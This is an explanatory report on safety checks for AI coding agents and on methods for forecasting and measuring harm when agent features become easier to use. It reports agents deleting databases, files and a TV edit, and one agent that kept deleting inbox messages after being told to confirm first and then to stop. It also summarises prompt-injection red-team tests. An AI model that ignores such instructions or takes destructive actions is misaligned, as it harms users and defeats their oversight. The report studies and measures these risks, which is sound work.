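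| 86% | 8.9 times | 0.98 times |

Users would have to stop about 86 per cent of dangerous commands to do as well as the check. Removing the permission prompts without replacing them increases harm however closely users pay attention, and the increase is largest for the most careful users.

The check also has to be much better than the people it replaces, and it may not be. In a second group in Yan's experiment, automatic review blocked about 54 per cent of excessive actions, slightly fewer than people blocked when they decided for themselves. The difference could easily be due to chance. But if those two rates held and use rose by 25 per cent, about 40 per cent more excessive actions would go ahead. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because going beyond the user's request is less serious than running a destructive command and harder for an outsider to recognise.

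The flagged sessions suggest a benefit somewhere in between. Taken at face value, they show that serious accidents were 0.38 times as common in auto mode, or 0.48 times after allowing for 25 per cent more use.

The effect of the new default also depends on who switches. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous commands, 25 in bypass sessions and 75 in sessions with manual approval, and about 90 of them run before the change. If everyone on manual approval switches to auto mode and uses the agent 25 per cent more, but the bypass users don't switch, about 35 run, 25 of them in bypass sessions. If the bypass users also switch, and use the agent as much as before, 13 run. Once the manual-approval users have switched, persuading the bypass users to do the same could prevent more accidents than any further improvement to the check.

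Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the planted commands. He thinks it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worries more about prompt injection than about agents deleting the wrong files. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested for prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded in bypass mode, so auto mode added little to the models' own resistance in this test.

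### How users loosen control

Users tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, before the default changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. The study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code started out asking about every action, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to what they had always wanted. People who lost work to an agent may also have stopped using it, which would leave mostly satisfied people among the experienced users.

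For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 48 per cent of those asked about permissions believed they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, developers check the riskiest requests most carefully, and the overall approval rate makes them look more careless than they are. However, they were describing their own habits and may have overstated how careful they are.

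Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 per cent) than among the rest (67 per cent). Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

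Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. Most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also click through more prompts. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so their percentages may not apply to developers in general.

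### Reports of deleted data

News reports describe agents doing serious damage, sometimes within minutes. In April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions, which are links that make one folder's contents appear in another place. An agent with access to a television production's server reportedly deleted the edit of a finished season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

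Watching an agent that acts this quickly is a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. That works when an agent spends an hour on the wrong approach, but not when it deletes a database in nine seconds. Telling the agent to be careful may not work either. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An agent can ignore an instruction like hers, whereas a permission prompt holds the action back until the user answers.

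No one knows how many such accidents have happened. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But the true number is almost certainly higher than 188, because most people who lose files to an agent don't tell a journalist or a security company.

Even a complete count of accidents would need to be compared with how much people use coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Its analysis covered about 235,000 people, who at 20 hours each would alone account for 4.7 million hours a week. The deletions are therefore good evidence that a single accident can be severe, but they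 can't show whether agents are becoming more or less dangerous to use.

### Court filings with invented citations

There is a longer record of a different kind of accident, in which someone files a court document citing cases that a chatbot made up. AI makes legal drafting much easier, but checking a citation takes about as long as before. A lawyer who found precedents by reading them could hardly cite one that didn't exist, so the slower method checked that cases were real without making it a separate step.

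Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025, with about 90 per cent of the decisions written that year. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

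However, new cases now seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. The quarterly figures and the 2025 total add up to about 230 fewer cases than the November total, so many older cases were probably added to the database late. Recent quarters may grow in the same way, which could erase some of the decline.

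No one knows how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody counts how many filings use AI. Charlotin notes that his database does not track AI use in general, and Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how hard it is to prove that AI is adding to the courts' workload. Use does appear to be growing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students working at firms over the summer used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If use has risen while the number of new cases of invented citations has fallen, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped, perhaps by a lot. Alternatively, judges may have tired of the subject and mention fewer invented citations in their decisions.

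Hicks writes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. An easier tool attracts newcomers like these, who are less able to spot a mistake. The count also doesn't measure what they gained. Some of them presumably filed a better argument than they could have written alone, and a court would have no reason to record that AI had helped.

### Do safer agents get riskier work?

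A protection can lose some of its value if people respond to it by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In the best-known argument for this effect, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that car safety rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who then drove less carefully. In an interview with Chicago Booth, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the regulation and found no benefit.

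Later work gives little support to an offset that large. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) points to several studies in which seat belts and safer car designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used records of seat belt use from every American jurisdiction. It found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation.

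People could offset the benefit by using an agent more, giving it more dangerous work or paying less attention. The calculation above already includes 25 per cent more use. The other two would cancel the rest of the benefit only if dangerous commands became about six times as common per hour of use, or the average accident six times as harmful. That seems unlikely for a programmer who continues with the same projects. It is more plausible at a company that starts giving agents access to its live systems, because one serious accident there could do more harm than the loss of thousands of scratch files.

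The direct evidence is mixed. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m., which he said only auto mode made possible. But the same engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and the Gusto engineer does so for live infrastructure. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. These users give auto mode more work but keep the riskiest work out of it. However, Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and less careful ones may behave differently.

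Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention to permission prompts when the agent ran in a sandbox, and 82 per cent of the practitioners surveyed were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. This is a fairly sensible form of risk compensation, since the sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do. Wu and colleagues' survey is less reassuring. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. The survey compared different people at one time, so it may only show that some developers are generally more relaxed than others.

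Yan's experiment included a third group, who set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action one by one, even though they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and so should have had more attention for each. In 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to be asked each time, and they then approved most of the agent's requests. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the dangerous cases were already under control, but the groups differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't confirm this.

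Who bears the loss may matter as much as how people perceive the risk. In Peltzman's account, the extra deaths that offset the benefit of safety regulation were among people outside the car. A developer who lets an agent work on a customer database with few permission checks is in a similar position, because the developer saves time while the customers would bear much of the damage.

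## Forecasting the effect of a new agent feature

A company that is about to make an agent easier to use can't know what people will do with the new version, but it can make a rough forecast, which will also show which of its guesses most need checking. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a property of the whole system, including its tools and interface, so a new button is a reason to reassess a product even if the model hasn't changed. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods.

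A simple forecast takes six steps:

1. List what the feature makes easier, and for whom.
2. Check that capability stays the same.
3. Trace one path to misuse and one to an accident.
4. Choose reference cases and say why they fit.
5. Set a range for each input.
6. Find out which input changes the answer most.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can read, sort and send email. Connecting it to a mailbox takes an hour of changing technical settings, and the assistant stops when the user closes the window. The new version connects in one click and runs unattended. The product and its figures are invented.

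### What gets easier, and for whom

A lawful user saves most of an hour once. She no longer has to sit with the agent, so nobody is there to notice when it makes a mistake. An offender whose accounts keep getting banned saves that time with each new account, and he can leave several agents running at once. Other people who had thought about misusing the old version gave up when they saw the settings page.

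Capability stays the same here, because a determined expert could have followed the old version's instructions and left the window open. If the company released a stronger model on the same day, it would need a separate forecast for that model.

Some AI companies have based safety thresholds on how much effort a model saves its user. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of a cyber attack. A 2023 draft from OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped that measure for unknown reasons. Companies apply such thresholds to models, but a redesign can save as much effort as a better model. In the example, the effort needed for a misuse attempt falls twelvefold.

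### The path to misuse

In the misuse path, someone connects the agent to a mailbox, gives it a list of strangers and a false story, and takes money from anyone who believes it. Each run through a list counts as one attempt. With the old version, people make 1,000 attempts a month. Each attempt takes 60 minutes and 5 per cent succeed, so there are 50 successful frauds a month.

In the new version an attempt takes 5 minutes. If the effort elasticity is 0.3, attempts rise by a factor of $12^{0.3}$, to about 2,107 a month. People would have made 40 per cent of the extra 1,107 attempts with some other tool, which leaves about 664 that are really additional. The newcomers are less skilled than the existing offenders, and only 2 per cent of their attempts succeed. The rise in successful misuse is therefore:

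$$(12^{0.3} - 1) \times (1 - 0.4) \times \frac{0.02}{0.05} \approx 27\%$$

That is about 13 more successful frauds a month. The company's own records would show a rise of about 44 per cent, because they include the frauds that moved from other tools.

These figures hold only if the 60 minutes cover the whole attempt. If the fraud also takes nine hours to prepare the story and collect the money, the redesign cuts the total from 600 minutes to 545, attempts rise by 3 per cent, and successful misuse rises by less than 1 per cent. Forecasters could easily overlook those nine hours, because the team that builds a feature knows how long the set-up takes but not how long a fraud takes.

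### Reference cases and ranges

Few people have an intuition about elasticities, but a forecaster can turn one into an easier question. Of 100 people who would make the attempt if it took five minutes, how many would still make it if it took an hour? If each person makes one attempt, an elasticity of 0.3 implies 47 people, 0.1 implies 78, and 0.5 implies 29.

Two earlier cases help show which of these is plausible. After police seized booter sites in December 2022, 60 to 80 per cent of the expected attacks still took place. This case is relevant because most customers were unskilled and could look for a substitute online. When X limited Grok's replies to paying users, harmful images may have fallen to 22 per cent of their earlier number. This case is relevant because one tool became more expensive while its audience stayed the same. Nobody measured either obstacle in minutes, and fear of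 the police probably contributed to both falls. Fraudsters may also be harder to deter because they want money, which most booter customers and Grok users did not. A range from 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable, with the lower half somewhat more likely.

For displacement, the reference cases run from the German helmet law, where at most 6 per cent of the prevented thefts turned into car thefts, to MrDeepfakes, whose closure caused no visible fall in posting on the other sites. Email fraudsters can choose among many tools, so the range should lean towards high displacement. This table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

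| Input | Central value | Range | Rise in successful misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort elasticity | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 7% to 59% |
| Newcomers' success rate | 2% | 1% to 5% | 13% to 66% |
| Share of extra attempts displaced | 40% | 80% to 20% | 9% to 35% |
| Effort before the change | 60 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 17% to 38% |
| Share of additional attempts by existing offenders | None | None to half | 27% to 46% |

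The forecast depends most on elasticity and the newcomers' success rate. The success rate is probably easier to study, because a company can check how often inexperienced people succeed when they misuse its current product. The last row matters because existing offenders may use the time they save to make more attempts, and 5 per cent of their attempts succeed.

Successful misuse would rise by less than 1 per cent if the first four inputs all took their lowest values, and would roughly quadruple if they all took their highest, but neither case is likely. Forecasters usually run a simulation that draws every input at random from its range thousands of times, then look at the spread of results. They should not draw the inputs independently here. If many people join in because the fraud has become easy, the average newcomer is probably less capable, so a high elasticity should go with a low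 success rate.

### The path to an accident

Accidents take fewer steps. A user leaves the agent running, and it misreads an instruction and deletes a message or sends one to the wrong person before anybody notices. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a similar calculation to estimate real harm from a test score, multiplying the failure rate by how common the situation is and how bad each failure is. Safety tests measure only the failure rate, so a forecaster has to estimate the other two separately.

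In the example, sessions rise from 1 million to 1.6 million a month. The agent still makes an error in one session in 2,000, so errors rise from 500 to 800. Previously, users caught 30 per cent of errors in time, but they catch only 10 per cent when the agent runs unattended. Uncaught errors therefore rise from 350 to 720 a month. Measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply, extra use accounts for about two-thirds of the increase and reduced attention for the rest.

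Anthropic's testers are a closer reference case for users' attention than Yan's participants, because they were trying to get other work done. They stopped 14 per cent of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants, who had nothing else to do, stopped 60 per cent. The assumed 30 per cent catch rate for the old version may therefore be too high, in which case the new version increases uncaught errors by less. If users had caught only 14 per cent before, uncaught errors would have risen from 430 to 720.

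The weakest assumption is that the error rate stays at one in 2,000. An unattended agent reads whatever arrives in the mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can send it a prompt injection. New users may also give it vaguer instructions. If the error rate doubled, 1,440 errors a month would go uncaught, more than any plausible change in attention would cause. A company can test the assumption before release by running the agent on realistic mailboxes that include hostile messages.

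The forecast should also subtract the mistakes that people would have made doing these jobs by hand. If they made one uncaught mistake for every 10,000 jobs, the 600,000 extra sessions would prevent 60 human mistakes, and the net increase would be 310 instead of 370.

### How published models handle effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure obstacles in time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. Theirs concerns beginners who try to cause large-scale harm with the help of an AI assistant, and its central formula is:

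$$\text{risk} = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who has spent time $t$. The time hired testers need to get past the safeguards gives an estimate of the delay a real offender would face. Suppose someone would give up after ten weeks and the safeguards take up four of those weeks, so he gets only as far as an unhindered person would in six. If the chance of success is 10 per cent after ten unhindered weeks and 3 per cent after six, the safeguards cut the risk from this person by 70 per cent.

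The model holds the number of attempts, $a$, fixed, so an easier product gets people further in the time they were going to spend anyway but doesn't lead anyone new to try. That may be tolerable for projects that take months, and the model counts something as an attempt only if a beginner spends more than two weeks on it. For the email agent, a fixed $a$ would leave out nearly the whole effect. The fix is fairly simple because $f(t)$ already describes how much time people will spend. With a similar estimate that also covered people who currently don't try, the model could be used to calculate how many would start when the required effort fell. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false.

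Clymer and colleagues also spread the start times of attempts evenly and simulate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a company that needs one month to react has enough time. This margin exists only because each attempt is slow. Someone can complete a five-minute attempt the same afternoon the safeguards fail, and the paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem.

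*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating ease of access, because it keeps the model the same and changes only who can get it and how. It estimates $67.9 billion a year in extra cybercrime damage if the public can use the model through an API. The estimate falls to $0.32 billion, about 200 times less, if only vetted customers have access. If anyone can download and modify the model, the estimate is double the one for public API access.

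These figures show how much the answer can depend on access, but they aren't evidence that it does, because Anterola and colleagues chose the multiplier for each kind of access themselves and describe the values as illustrative. Each multiplier also combines several factors, including how many people get access, how fast they can work and how likely they are to escape detection. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting excludes beginners far more effectively than state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. This fits the evidence on casual and committed offenders, but the size of the difference is also a guess.

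Their assumptions about newcomers are useful for the email example. For the most difficult attacks, they assume 10 to 20 per cent of existing attempts succeed, but at most 1 per cent of the attempts that AI adds. For phishing, they assume the added attempts succeed slightly more often than existing ones, 12 per cent against 10, because the AI helps with the work. Email fraud is closer to phishing, so the 2 per cent success rate for newcomers in the example might be too low. However, existing offenders in the example already had the same AI, so it gives newcomers no advantage over them. A rate of 5 per cent is still worth testing, and it gives the 66 per cent rise in the table.

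Anterola and colleagues also leave out defenders' use of AI. They calculate that the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion if defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the extra damage from common attacks such as phishing. The email forecast also leaves out defenders' responses. Spam filters might recognise the agent's messages within weeks and lower the success rate for everyone.

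### Asking experts

When no reference case fits, forecasters usually ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' report on cyber attacks, describes how to do this. It recommends separate estimates of the number of offenders and the number of attempts each one makes, since AI can both attract new offenders and speed up existing ones. Experts each give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. To check whether reviewers read carefully, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three.

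Murray and colleagues used this method with nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts disagreed about whether AI would increase the number of attacks per group. Some argued that the technical work takes most of a group's time, so automating it would free the group to attack more often. Others questioned whether a group would want to, since more attacks attract more police attention. The same question matters in the email example, where the answer rises from 27 to as much as 46 per cent if existing offenders make some of the additional attempts.

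The experts also disagreed about how many newcomers to expect. Ransomware groups often rent their software from a larger operation, which has to accept them first. One such operation, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts therefore thought the hardest barrier to entry was not technical, and expected few newcomers. This argument is weaker for email fraud, because an email fraudster needs nobody's permission.

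The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chance that a step would succeed, partly because a probability can't exceed one, while a quantity has no upper limit. This makes the effects of ease of use harder to forecast, because friction mainly affects quantities. Language models imitating experts gave probabilities within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases, the human estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times the models' estimates.

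The experts' own ranges also didn't reliably show how much to trust them. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to report a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A company should therefore publish the separate estimates alongside the average and try the forecast with each expert's numbers. If its decision depends on which expert it believes, it should investigate that disagreement first.

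### Weighing harm against lawful users' time

Suppose 20,000 lawful users connect the email agent each month and each saves 55 minutes. Together they save about 18,300 hours, worth $367,000 at $20 an hour. If a successful fraud costs its victim $500 and an average uncaught error costs $20, the 13 extra frauds and 370 extra errors do about $14,000 of harm. Keeping the old version would cost lawful users about 26 times as much as the harm it prevented, even without counting the time they spent watching the agent.

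A few very bad accidents could reverse this. If one uncaught error in 1,000 does $1 million of damage, for example by sending a client's confidential files to a competitor, the average cost of an error rises from $20 to about $1,020. The extra harm is then about $384,000 a month, slightly more than the value of the time saved. With 370 extra errors a month, an accident this bad would happen about once every three months, and a short test before release could easily miss it. Forecasters should therefore study the worst errors as carefully as they estimate the number of errors.

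A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the losses. A company might reasonably count a dollar lost by a stranger, who never chose to use the agent, as worse than a dollar of inconvenience to a customer. It should state the weight it chooses, because the weight can decide the result as easily as the elasticity can.

### Friction for everyone or only for risky actions

The company could also keep the one-click connection but have the agent ask before it acts, either in every session or only in the riskiest ones, such as those where it is about to delete many messages or write to someone new.

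Suppose each interruption takes 20 seconds. If the agent asks in every session, users go back to catching 30 per cent of errors instead of 10. If it asks only in the riskiest 5 per cent of sessions, which contain 60 per cent of the errors, users pay more attention to each request and catch half of the errors in those sessions.

| | Ask in every session | Ask in the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions a month | 1.6 million | 80,000 |
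| Users' time | 8,900 hours | 440 hours |
| Errors prevented | 160 | 192 |
| Cost per error prevented, at $20 an hour | $1,100 | $46 |

Asking about risky sessions prevents more errors than asking every time and takes a twentieth of the time. If the average error costs $20, both designs cost more than they save. If it costs $1,020, asking about risky sessions clearly saves more than it costs, while asking every time still costs slightly more than it saves. If the company picked the sessions at random, each prevented error would cost about $560.

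Checks can even save users time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model of when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. Frequent stops waste time, but rare ones mean that more work has to be redone after an error. A simplified version of this trade-off gives the best number of steps between checks:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{p\,r}}$$

Here $c$ is the time a check takes, $p$ is the chance of an error at each step, and $r$ is the time needed to redo a step. If a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds, and one step in 20 has an error, the agent should stop for a check every four or five steps. If only one step in 2,000 has an error, it should stop about every 45 steps.

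Zhou and colleagues tested their own model with 48 people. Stopping to check at intermediate points cut the time per task by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. They designed the model to save time and assumed that people can redo whatever went wrong, but nobody can take back an email that has reached the wrong person. Actions like that have to be checked before they happen, even when errors are rare.

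Designers of chatbot warnings also have to decide how often to interrupt users. *Safety Nudges* (2026) advises them to focus warnings on serious concerns, cut redundant ones and let users control how often warnings appear. Participants saw the warnings for only about a week, so the study can't show whether people would still read them after months.

Google uses targeted friction on a much larger scale, adding extra checks when a login looks suspicious. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* that checks using a person's own device blocked over 94 per cent of hijacking attempts that began with phishing, and all automated ones. Questions about things the owner should know stopped as few as 10 per cent of the phishing-based attempts. The type of check evidently matters a great deal, since a thief who has tricked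 someone out of a password can often trick them out of an answer too.

These checks often stopped legitimate users from signing in. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52 per cent failed, although 97 per cent got into their accounts within a short time. Such a high failure rate is tolerable only because most logins face no check. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, in *Verify It's You*, studied 65 people and found that they considered risk-based checks easier to use than comparable systems with a second login step, and more secure than a password alone.

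Even well-targeted checks fall mostly on innocent people when offenders are rare. Suppose 100 of an email agent's 100,000 users are fraudsters, and a check picks out 80 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else. It stops 80 fraudsters and about 2,000 lawful users, or 25 lawful users for every fraudster. If those lawful users had the same results as Google's users, about 1,000 would fail the check on their first try and about 60 would still be locked out a little later. Checking everyone would inconvenience nearly 1,000 lawful users for each fraudster.

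A company can also decide which individual requests to refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, and how much expertise the attack would take without the model. It also considers how often legitimate users ask for the same thing, because refusing a common request inconveniences many people and a rare request is more likely to come from an attacker. But security researchers also make rare requests, so a rule that counts rarity against a request could most hinder the people who find and fix flaws.

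Friction for everyone has some advantages over targeted checks. The company doesn't have to inspect what users are doing, which for an email agent means reading private correspondence. Friction for everyone is also harder to avoid, because offenders can learn what triggers a targeted check and stay just below it. If the agent asks for proof of identity once an account has written to 50 strangers in a day, a fraudster can open ten accounts and write to 49 from each. Connecting those accounts would have taken ten hours under the old version, but takes a few minutes with one-click connection. The message limit may therefore work only if the company also keeps some friction at sign-up.

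## Measuring the effect during a rollout

For the one-click email agent, the forecast was 27 per cent more successful fraud and about twice as many uncaught errors. Once the new version is out, the company can measure how accurate the forecast was. Customers who switch the new version on would probably have a different accident rate from customers who don't, even if the feature had no effect, so comparing the two groups is not a reliable way to measure its effect.

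### Comparing people who chose differently

Experienced users may try a new version sooner, and they tend to give clearer instructions. Customers with delicate work may stay with the old one. But the first to switch may also be the people who worry least about risk, and they may be careless in other ways.

Suppose experienced users have one accident per 10,000 sessions with the old version and beginners have four, and the new version raises both rates by half. The two groups run equally many sessions, but experienced users choose the new version for 80 per cent of theirs and beginners for only 20 per cent. The company then records 2.4 accidents per 10,000 sessions with the new version and 3.4 with the old, so the new version looks about 30 per cent safer even though it made accidents more common in both groups.

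Analysts usually try to correct for such differences by comparing users who are otherwise alike. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested how well this works on four Twitter features. Twitter had withheld each feature from a random group and given it by default to another, in which between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out. The researchers could therefore compare the true effect with what they would have concluded from only the users who kept the feature and those who opted out.

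For three of the features, including the algorithm-ranked timeline, the second method got the direction of the effect wrong. People who opted out spent more time on Twitter, although the randomised trials showed that the features increased time spent there. The fourth feature filtered out low-quality notifications, and the method overstated its effect by 2.5 to 5 times. Adjusting for up to 12 characteristics, such as the age of the account, didn't fix the problem. More data wouldn't have helped either, because each comparison already covered millions of users. Perhaps people opted out when a feature didn't suit them, and Twitter had no record of which users each feature suited.

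Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions has the same weakness, because users had picked their own permission mode.

### Letting chance decide

The standard remedy is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version while the company offers everyone else the new one. The difference in harm between the groups is the effect of offering the feature, whether or not people use it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by take-up gives the effect on those who use the feature:

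$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{harm rate if offered} - \text{harm rate in holdout}}{\text{share of the offered group that uses it}}$$

If there are 1.2 accidents per 10,000 sessions among people offered the feature and 1.0 among people not offered it, and 40 per cent of those offered it use it, the feature adds 0.5 accidents per 10,000 sessions for those who use it. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* explains that this calculation works only if the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it.

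A company deciding whether to change a default mostly needs to know the effect of offering the feature. But *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) warns that this effect may not carry over to a setting where people have different reasons to accept the offer. So a trial in which 20 per cent of customers opt in is a poor guide to what happens when the feature is on for everybody.

The company should also count harms per account, because making the agent easier to use changes the number of sessions. In the email forecast, uncaught errors rise by 29 per cent, from 3.5 to 4.5 per 10,000 sessions. If all the extra sessions come from existing accounts, uncaught errors per account rise by 106 per cent.

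Holdouts get harder to run once people depend on a tool. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, found this when it repeated a trial that randomly allowed or banned AI on programmers' tasks. Some programmers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR considered the results unreliable and thought they probably understated how much AI speeds up the work. If the email company withholds one-click connection for a year, its keenest customers may leave for a rival. Offenders can escape a holdout more easily, since someone with ten accounts will soon find one that has the feature. Assigning people by payment card or device, rather than by account, would make it harder for them to escape.

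Another approach is to release the feature in some regions before others, in random order, and compare the changes:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{early}_{\text{after}} - \text{early}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{late}_{\text{after}} - \text{late}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose accidents per 10,000 sessions rise from 1.0 to 1.6 in the early regions and from 1.1 to 1.3 in the late ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4. This is the effect of making the feature available to a whole region, so it includes people who sign up because they heard about it. Including them matters for measuring misuse, because many people who would misuse AI only if it were easier to use may not be customers yet.

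Without the late regions, the company could only compare rates of harm before and after the change, which can easily mislead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several of OpenAI's ChatGPT models. The typical rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during this time, which may explain some of the variation.

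Anthropic rolled out its change to Claude Code's permissions by subscription type. Individual and team plans got the new default in August 2026, while Enterprise customers still didn't have it in late October. The delay gave companies' administrators time to review the change, but customers weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and large companies probably supervise their programmers differently. Comparing trends in the two groups would still be more informative than comparing users who chose different modes.

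If everyone already has the feature, the company can randomly show some people a banner that encourages them to use it. It then divides the difference in harm by the difference in use:

$$\text{effect on those persuaded} = \frac{\text{harm rate with banner} - \text{harm rate without}}{\text{share using it with banner} - \text{share using it without}}$$

This method estimates the effect only for people who use the feature because of the banner. They are an unusual group, but possibly the right one to study, since a small push was enough to get them to use it. The estimate also assumes that the banner affects harm only by getting people to use the feature. If the banner advertises the feature as safe, people may become less careful even when they don't use the feature.

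### How many sessions a trial needs

Harm is rare, so these trials have to be large. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sessions in each group. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the feature has no effect, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. To detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 harms per 10,000 sessions, the company needs about 785,000 sessions in each group. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it needs about 78 million.

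For rare harms, the formula reduces to a rule about how many harms the holdout must contain. If $d$ is the proportional rise, the number is about $7.85(2+d)/d^2$:

| Rise to detect | Harms needed in the holdout | Sessions per group at 1 harm in 10,000 | Sessions per group at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 16.5 million | 1.65 billion |
| 25% | 283 | 2.8 million | 283 million |
| 50% | 78 | 785,000 | 78 million |
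| 100% | 24 | 235,000 | 24 million |

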